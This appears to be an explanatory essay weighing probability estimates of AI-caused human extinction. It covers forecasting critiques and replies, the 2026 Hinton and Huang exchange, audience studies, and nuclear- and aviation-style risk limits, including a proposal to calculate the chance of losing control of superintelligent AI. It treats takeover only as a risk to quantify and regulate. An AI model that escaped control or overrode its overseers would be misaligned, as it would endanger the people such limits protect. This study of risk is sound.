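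A simpler check is also possible, which is to count how many of the predicted events happen. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only 5% of the time. So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate their case when they call overestimation of rare events "simply empirically undetectable". But nobody has hundreds of questions that resemble human extinction, and exposing an exaggerated estimate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 of them. The alien example is therefore a better argument against relying on track records than the scoring arithmetic is.

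### Why the estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the people who make these estimates lean towards high ones. Many researchers enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Many forecasters also belong to communities that worry about extinction. (In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, however, those who had thought least about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else.)

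They also think scoring rules encourage caution. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. Suppose someone gives equal weight to probabilities of one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100. The middle value is 0.01%, but the answer with the best expected score is the average, 0.34%. The average is the right probability for a single event when the true rate is unknown, as with the three possible rates for nuclear war, so this isn't really a bias.

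*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a mistake that inflates estimates. An imaginary friend, Ed, who knows little about volcanoes, is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If an influential person makes the same mistake about a new danger, others may adopt the number until it looks like a consensus.

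Estimates that multiply the probabilities of the steps to an AI catastrophe can also be too low if they treat the steps as unrelated. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver's main mistake was to treat the stages as unrelated. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

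### The case for giving a number anyway

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* and argues that numbers help people find out why they disagree. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise the extinction estimate to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The worried person thinks the attack is 80% likely and would move only to 10.2%.

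The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction, already gives 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original total. But the mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have spotted it if the sceptic had only called everything "very unlikely".

Hickman also values forecasts for showing how opinion changes. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure reached 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasting works for wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that it works for geopolitics. Hickman hopes that people who predict AI progress well will also judge its dangers well. In the 2022 tournament, however, forecasters' short-run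 accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk.

People who refuse to give a number still have to judge how likely something is. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for calling AI extinction a "distant possibility" without saying whether that meant 1% or 33%. Narayanan and Kapoor also make rough quantitative judgements. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies a limit of around 0.015%.

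In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander defends giving probabilities to one-off events. He argues that a probability describes the balance between possible outcomes, not how much the speaker knows, so someone can give 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin with an unknown bias. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that one-off events can have probabilities. They object to governments using a probability that nobody can justify, and the coin example doesn't answer that objection.

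### Who has to prove what

Alexander calls it a fallacy to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a huge alien spaceship approaching, the lack of precedent would not be reassuring. Price (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from risk management in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

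Price, a philosopher, borrows a comparison between emergency rooms and criminal courts from Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors treat many suspected heart attacks that turn out not to be real, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat AI restrictions more as a court would, while Price wants them to treat extinction warnings more as an emergency room would. Better forecasts alone would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about which mistake is worse.

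A government can sometimes act without an exact probability. Suppose a safety measure does as much harm to society as 100,000 deaths would and halves the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. The measure is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.0025%, so the decision is the same at 0.01%, 1% or 10%.

But the calculation also needs an estimate of what the measure would achieve, and p(doom) doesn't provide one, as a reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and they recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. Another reader asked why governments shouldn't also make sure their policies would work if the risk is high, and whether the two could be so confident about restrictions when everything else was so uncertain.

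### The argument in 2026

Statements by Anthropic researchers in September 2026 brought the dispute to a much larger audience. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and said that averaging baseless numbers produces another baseless number. This is a fair criticism of treating an average as a measurement, but combining forecasts did improve accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-run questions. Shendruk also argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as deepfake fraud and often benefits someone in the industry.

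Geoffrey Hinton still gives a 10–20% probability of AI causing human extinction, though Scribner reported that he told CNN people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then complained that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* that Hinton told the Guardian in October he was not making a prediction and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could happen. He compared the risk to getting into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would do.

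The comparison works only if the figure is roughly right. People accept much smaller risks every day when they get into cars, so a listener needs some reason to think the danger from AI is nearer 10% than one in a million. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton, as well as warning of the danger, joined 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes the danger seriously without settling on a probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he did not know how worried to be and the stakes were high. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That figure assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points. A relative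 cut of 0.1% would save about 800,000 lives if the risk were 10%, and about eight if it were one in a million. But research needs much less justification than a ban because it restricts nobody's freedom.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what such forecasts are for. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. Even an accurate forecast would not have helped the company choose a strategy.

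Harford sees some promise in a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which also forecasts smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people. People can check those forecasts. The project puts the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

However, small disasters may be a poor guide to extinction. titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, extended its trend to an attack that kills everyone on Earth, and got a probability of three in a billion over 50 years. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the result would be a thousand times lower. Data on past attacks is also little help in estimating the risk from weapons that terrorists don't yet have.

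### How audiences respond

Three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain give some evidence on whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Some participants read five news headlines and summaries about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

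The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely throughout. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference did not recur in the larger third experiment.

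This is fairly strong evidence that individual readers can worry about more than one kind of danger, but it does not show how officials divide their time or money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a Harvard survey that measured the effect of a longer argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people were present, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after the event.

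The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% overstates the effect, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The average rose by only six percentage points, and 61% of participants did not change their answer. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

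Participants' support for action barely depended on their probability estimates. Before the event, 43% of participants put the risk below 40%, but 93% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

These people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so they are a poor guide to the public. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement about priorities. The study also had no comparison group. People answered again right after the talk, when they may have felt pressure to agree, so the results can't show whether the change lasted. Soares and Kestin, the speaker and moderator, also wrote the study.

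Neither study varied the probability, so the results can't show whether "10%" alarms people more than "1%" or more than a warning with no number. Neither study measured whether giving a number makes people trust the speaker more.

### Limits instead of forecasts

Governments can also use probabilities as limits rather than predictions. A regulator decides how much risk is acceptable and requires the operator to stay below it. For existing nuclear plants, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency set a target of less than one accident with severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The target for new plants is ten times stricter.

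A risk of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year is remote for the neighbours of a single plant, but a world with 440 reactors accumulates 440 reactor-years every year.

| Yearly risk per reactor | Average wait for an accident at one reactor | Average wait among 440 reactors | Chance of at least one among 440 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 23 years | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 227 years | 12% |
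| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 2,270 years | 1.3% |

The unit matters just as much for AI. Price suggests starting from commercial aviation, where about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year give a risk of roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this figure as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity, but does not specify what would count as a flight for AI. If it is a year of AI development worldwide, a risk at this bound gives humanity a mean lifetime of 10 million years. If it is the release of one advanced model, and companies release 100 a year, the mean falls to 100,000 years.

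A strict limit can make some disagreements between forecasters irrelevant. If Price's figure applies to each year, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in a decade is over 100,000 times the limit, and the tournament superforecasters' much lower estimate, 0.38% by 2100, is still about 500 times the limit. But people can disagree about limits as much as about forecasts. Kent's proposed limit for particle colliders, 1 in 10^15 a year, is 100 million times stricter than Price's.

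The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that governments should follow the nuclear example by setting an acceptable level of extinction risk and requiring developers to show that they meet it. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues proposed that companies calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI before building it. They modeled the proposal on the calculations physicists made before the first nuclear test to check whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

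Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers choose and justify their own criteria for accepting a risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The code sets no maximum probability. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were using in 2025 also relied on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Companies can test for a capability much more easily than they can measure a one-in-10-million chance of extinction.

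A numerical limit is useful only if someone can estimate the risk honestly. Price recounts that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. The shuttle fleet eventually lost two crews in 135 missions. The engineers had no large trials to draw on, but their estimate was far closer to that record than the official target was.

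But they knew the machine and had test results for its parts. Nuclear engineers also estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup systems, because no company could run a reactor for millions of years to prove it safe. If nobody can make such an estimate for superintelligent AI, a limit of 1 in 10 million would in practice ban it. Price's principle supports putting the burden of proof on developers, while Narayanan and Kapoor would require the government to justify the ban first.
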